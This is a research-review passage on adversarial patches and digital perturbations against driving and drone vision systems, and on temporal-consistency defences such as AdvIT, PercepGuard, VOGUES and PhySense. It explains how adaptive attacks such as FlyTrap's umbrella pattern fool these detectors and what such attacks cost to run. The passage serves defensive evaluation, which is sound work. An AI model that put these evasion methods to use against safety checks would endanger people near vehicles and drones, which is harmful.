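Researchers have used temporal consistency to defend against attacks since at least 2017. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the game-playing agent's actions. If the agent would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the observed one, the defence reports an attack, and the agent can act on the predicted frame instead.

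Lin and colleagues state that their attacker does not know about the defence. They accept that the attacker may also have altered earlier frames, but expect little harm because the attacker designed the disturbance to fool the agent, not the predictor. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, would target both the agent and the predictor.

AdvIT applies a related check to ordinary video. It uses optical flow to turn earlier frames into a "pseudo frame", an estimate of the current frame. The vision model processes both frames, and AdvIT flags the current one if the outputs are inconsistent. AdvIT reports detection rates above 95%.

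Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, tested an adaptive attacker who had access to the detector and used expectation over transformation. The detection rate stayed "almost the same". They also found that a disturbance designed against one optical-flow method rarely worked against another.

The attacker was strong in knowledge but tightly limited in what it could change. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 optimisation steps but kept the $L_2$ norm of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, below 8, so that people would not notice it. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels that changes every value by 0.5 has a norm of

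$$\sqrt{100\times100\times3}\times0.5\approx 87$$

or more than ten times the limit. The result therefore supports AdvIT against faint digital noise, but it doesn't show that the defence would resist a poster.

A printed adversarial poster may be much harder for AdvIT to detect than faint noise fitted to one frame. Such noise can lose its effect when optical flow shifts and stretches the image, which produces the disagreement that AdvIT uses to detect attacks. A poster is already in the earlier frames, and the attacker has optimised it to survive changes of position and size. An accurate flow method would carry it into the pseudo frame almost intact, so the model could make the same mistake on both the real frame and the pseudo frame, without the attacker having to fool the flow method. Running AdvIT on a rendered billboard that comes into view gradually could test this.

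AdvIT takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds per check. In 0.4 seconds, a camera recording 12 frames per second would deliver almost five new frames. AdvIT also only detects an attack and does not repair the model's output, as *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out.

### Checking whether an object behaves like its class

PercepGuard (2023) compares an object's label with how its bounding box moves and changes shape. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, predicts the class from the boxes alone. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the boxes change like those of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. On BDD100K driving footage, it reportedly detected 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. If 5% of ordinary object tracks trigger an alarm, a street with 20 tracked objects produces one false alarm on average.

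PercepGuard performed less well in a test by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a test on 147 attacked sequences from BDD100K in which the detector mistakes cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781. The rates from its original evaluation would give an F1 score of 0.97 with equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences. The researchers found the attacked sequences difficult to construct. They were comparing PercepGuard with their own defence, which scored 0.812 to 0.834.

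*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent adaptive test, though on drones that follow people. The attacker opens an umbrella whose printed pattern makes the tracker draw too small a box around the person, so the drone treats the person as farther away and flies closer. To make one fixed pattern work for the whole flight, the researchers simulate the umbrella at a series of shrinking distances and average the attack's loss over them.

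To get past PercepGuard, they also make the false box keep a person's proportions. To get past VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and checks the person's pose over time, they optimise the pattern against the detector and pose network too. The table gives the share of cases in which each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Defence | Person, no umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
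|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The attack worked about as well when it also had to keep the box plausible. Its average success score was 53.6% without the extra terms, 57.3% with those for PercepGuard and 48.0% with those for VOGUES.

The PercepGuard result gives strong reason to doubt checks based only on box shape and movement, but it is less conclusive about how PercepGuard would perform in a car. The full defence can also use the vehicle's own speed, whereas Xie and colleagues gave the network only the last ten boxes. Their attack also targeted the box's size, while PercepGuard is meant to detect a wrong class.

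The VOGUES result is harder to interpret. The defence still raised an alarm in half of the attacked cases, but it raised one even more often for an ordinary umbrella, which would make it impractical for these drones. Xie and colleagues also had to rebuild its pose check because the original was not public, and their version may not work as well as the original.

They also tested VisionGuard, a defence that monitors the vehicle's own movement for sudden changes and is unrelated to the traffic-sign detector VisionGuard*. In a drone simulator, it raised no alarm under attack at any threshold they tried, even at thresholds where it raised one during ordinary tracking. That test used a single attacked sequence of about 13 seconds.

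PhySense (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates each object's size, texture and movement in three dimensions and identifies interactions such as one car following another. A statistical model called a conditional random field then searches for the set of labels that best fits all the objects together, so PhySense can correct a wrong label as well as report it.

Suppose a patch makes a truck's texture favour "pedestrian" by 100 to 1, while its size favours "truck" by 50 to 1 and its movement by 20 to 1. If the three cues are weighted equally, the combined evidence favours "truck" by 1,000 to 100, or 10 to 1. An adaptive attacker could try to make the same patch shrink the detected box as well. If size then favoured "truck" by only 2 to 1, the combined evidence would favour "pedestrian" by 100 to 40. The movement of neighbouring vehicles is harder to falsify with a single patch.

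On nuScenes, KITTI and simulated CARLA scenes, PhySense detected over 99% of wrong labels and corrected 98% on average. The researchers also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and got similar results, though performance dropped slightly when objects blocked one another. Even if PhySense raised no false alarms during the drive, its true rate could still be one every three hours.

The project page and abstract of *PhySense* claim resilience to adaptive attacks, but neither describes the attacker or gives a detection rate. Xie and colleagues argue that their method could get past PhySense by imitating plausible human behaviour, but they did not test this. A car designer cannot tell from either claim how much protection remains when an attacker targets size, texture and movement together.

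### Attacks that use time

Some attackers now include the relation between frames in their loss, but not always in a way that helps them avoid a consistency check. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving videos in words. Their method selects the most informative frames and alters the pixels of important objects. A second stage then lowers the similarity between neighbouring frames, which in simplified form is

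$$S=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(z_t,z_{t+1})$$

where $z_t$ is a network's internal summary of frame $t$. The full version gives more weight to moving regions. The attacker optimises on one public video model and transfers the altered video to others.

On BDD100K, the second stage raised the attack's success rate from 32.6% to 71% against Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% against Qwen2.5-VL. On 85 nuScenes scenes, success against the driving model Dolphins rose only from 37.6% to 47.1%. Bin Jahlan and colleagues judge success by how few words the new description shares with the original, so a harmless rewording may count as a successful attack.

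Despite its name, this attack breaks coherence. The idea is older than its use on driving models. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) also make neighbouring frames less alike. Such attacks can confuse a model that relies on smooth change, but they create the inconsistency that a defence such as AdvIT is designed to find. They also require digital access to the video.

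*FlyTrap*, by contrast, produces false boxes that change as gradually as real ones. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that erases objects from roadside camera streams almost in real time and fills the gaps consistently from frame to frame. Existing forensic detectors, which look for signs of image manipulation, gave no reliable protection against it. A benchmark for consistency checks needs attacks of this kind, because a check that catches an attack that disrupts the video may still miss one that keeps it smooth.

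### Where researchers can run an adaptive attack

The main practical question is whether the attacker can compute how a change to the pattern affects the defended system over a whole sequence.

| Test environment | Gradients back to the pattern | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto recorded video | Exact, apart from blocked steps in the defence | The researcher must work out the patch's position, size and light in every frame |
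| Patch composited into simulator video | Exact, apart from blocked steps in the defence | Errors in the corners and lighting |
| Patch rendered in the simulator | Approximate, through a second renderer | Every update needs new images |
| Closed-loop simulation | Approximate at best | Every update can change the car's path |
| Printed patch on a road | None | Every update needs a new print and new drives |

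Suppose an attack needs 500 updates, each based on ten approaches of 100 frames, for a total of 500,000 frames. If the model and defence take 0.05 seconds per frame, including the gradients, a pasted or composited attack takes about seven hours on one processor. A renderer that adds 0.1 seconds per frame raises this to about 21 hours. The same 5,000 approaches on a road would take 250 hours at three minutes each, plus the time to print 500 patterns.

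Computing gradients through a long sequence also uses a lot of memory, because the software has to store intermediate results for every frame. Researchers can reduce this by optimising the attack over shorter sections, but a section of ten frames will miss an effect that takes two seconds to develop. Each section needs to be at least as long as the stretch of video the defence uses to make a decision.

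If an attacker can't get gradients through a defence at all, they can search by trial and error. In a closed-loop test, each query could require a new drive. At ten seconds per drive, the 6,000 queries that Fernandez and colleagues used for each patch would take almost 17 hours if the simulation runs in real time. That is practical for one patch but not for hundreds of combinations of patch, street and weather. The stronger tracking attack could not be optimised through Armory's JPEG defence, but attacking that defence would have taken much less time, because substitute gradients for compression would probably have been enough.

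A practical compromise is to optimise on simulated sequences and print only the finished pattern. The *FlyTrap* trials show that this can work. Umbrellas optimised without the simulated approach never brought the drone within half a metre of the attacker. Those optimised with it brought the drone that close from all seven starting distances, against both trackers tested this way. For safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the tracked box regained its original size. The printed umbrellas were not optimised to get past PercepGuard or VOGUES, so the adaptive versions have not been tested physically.
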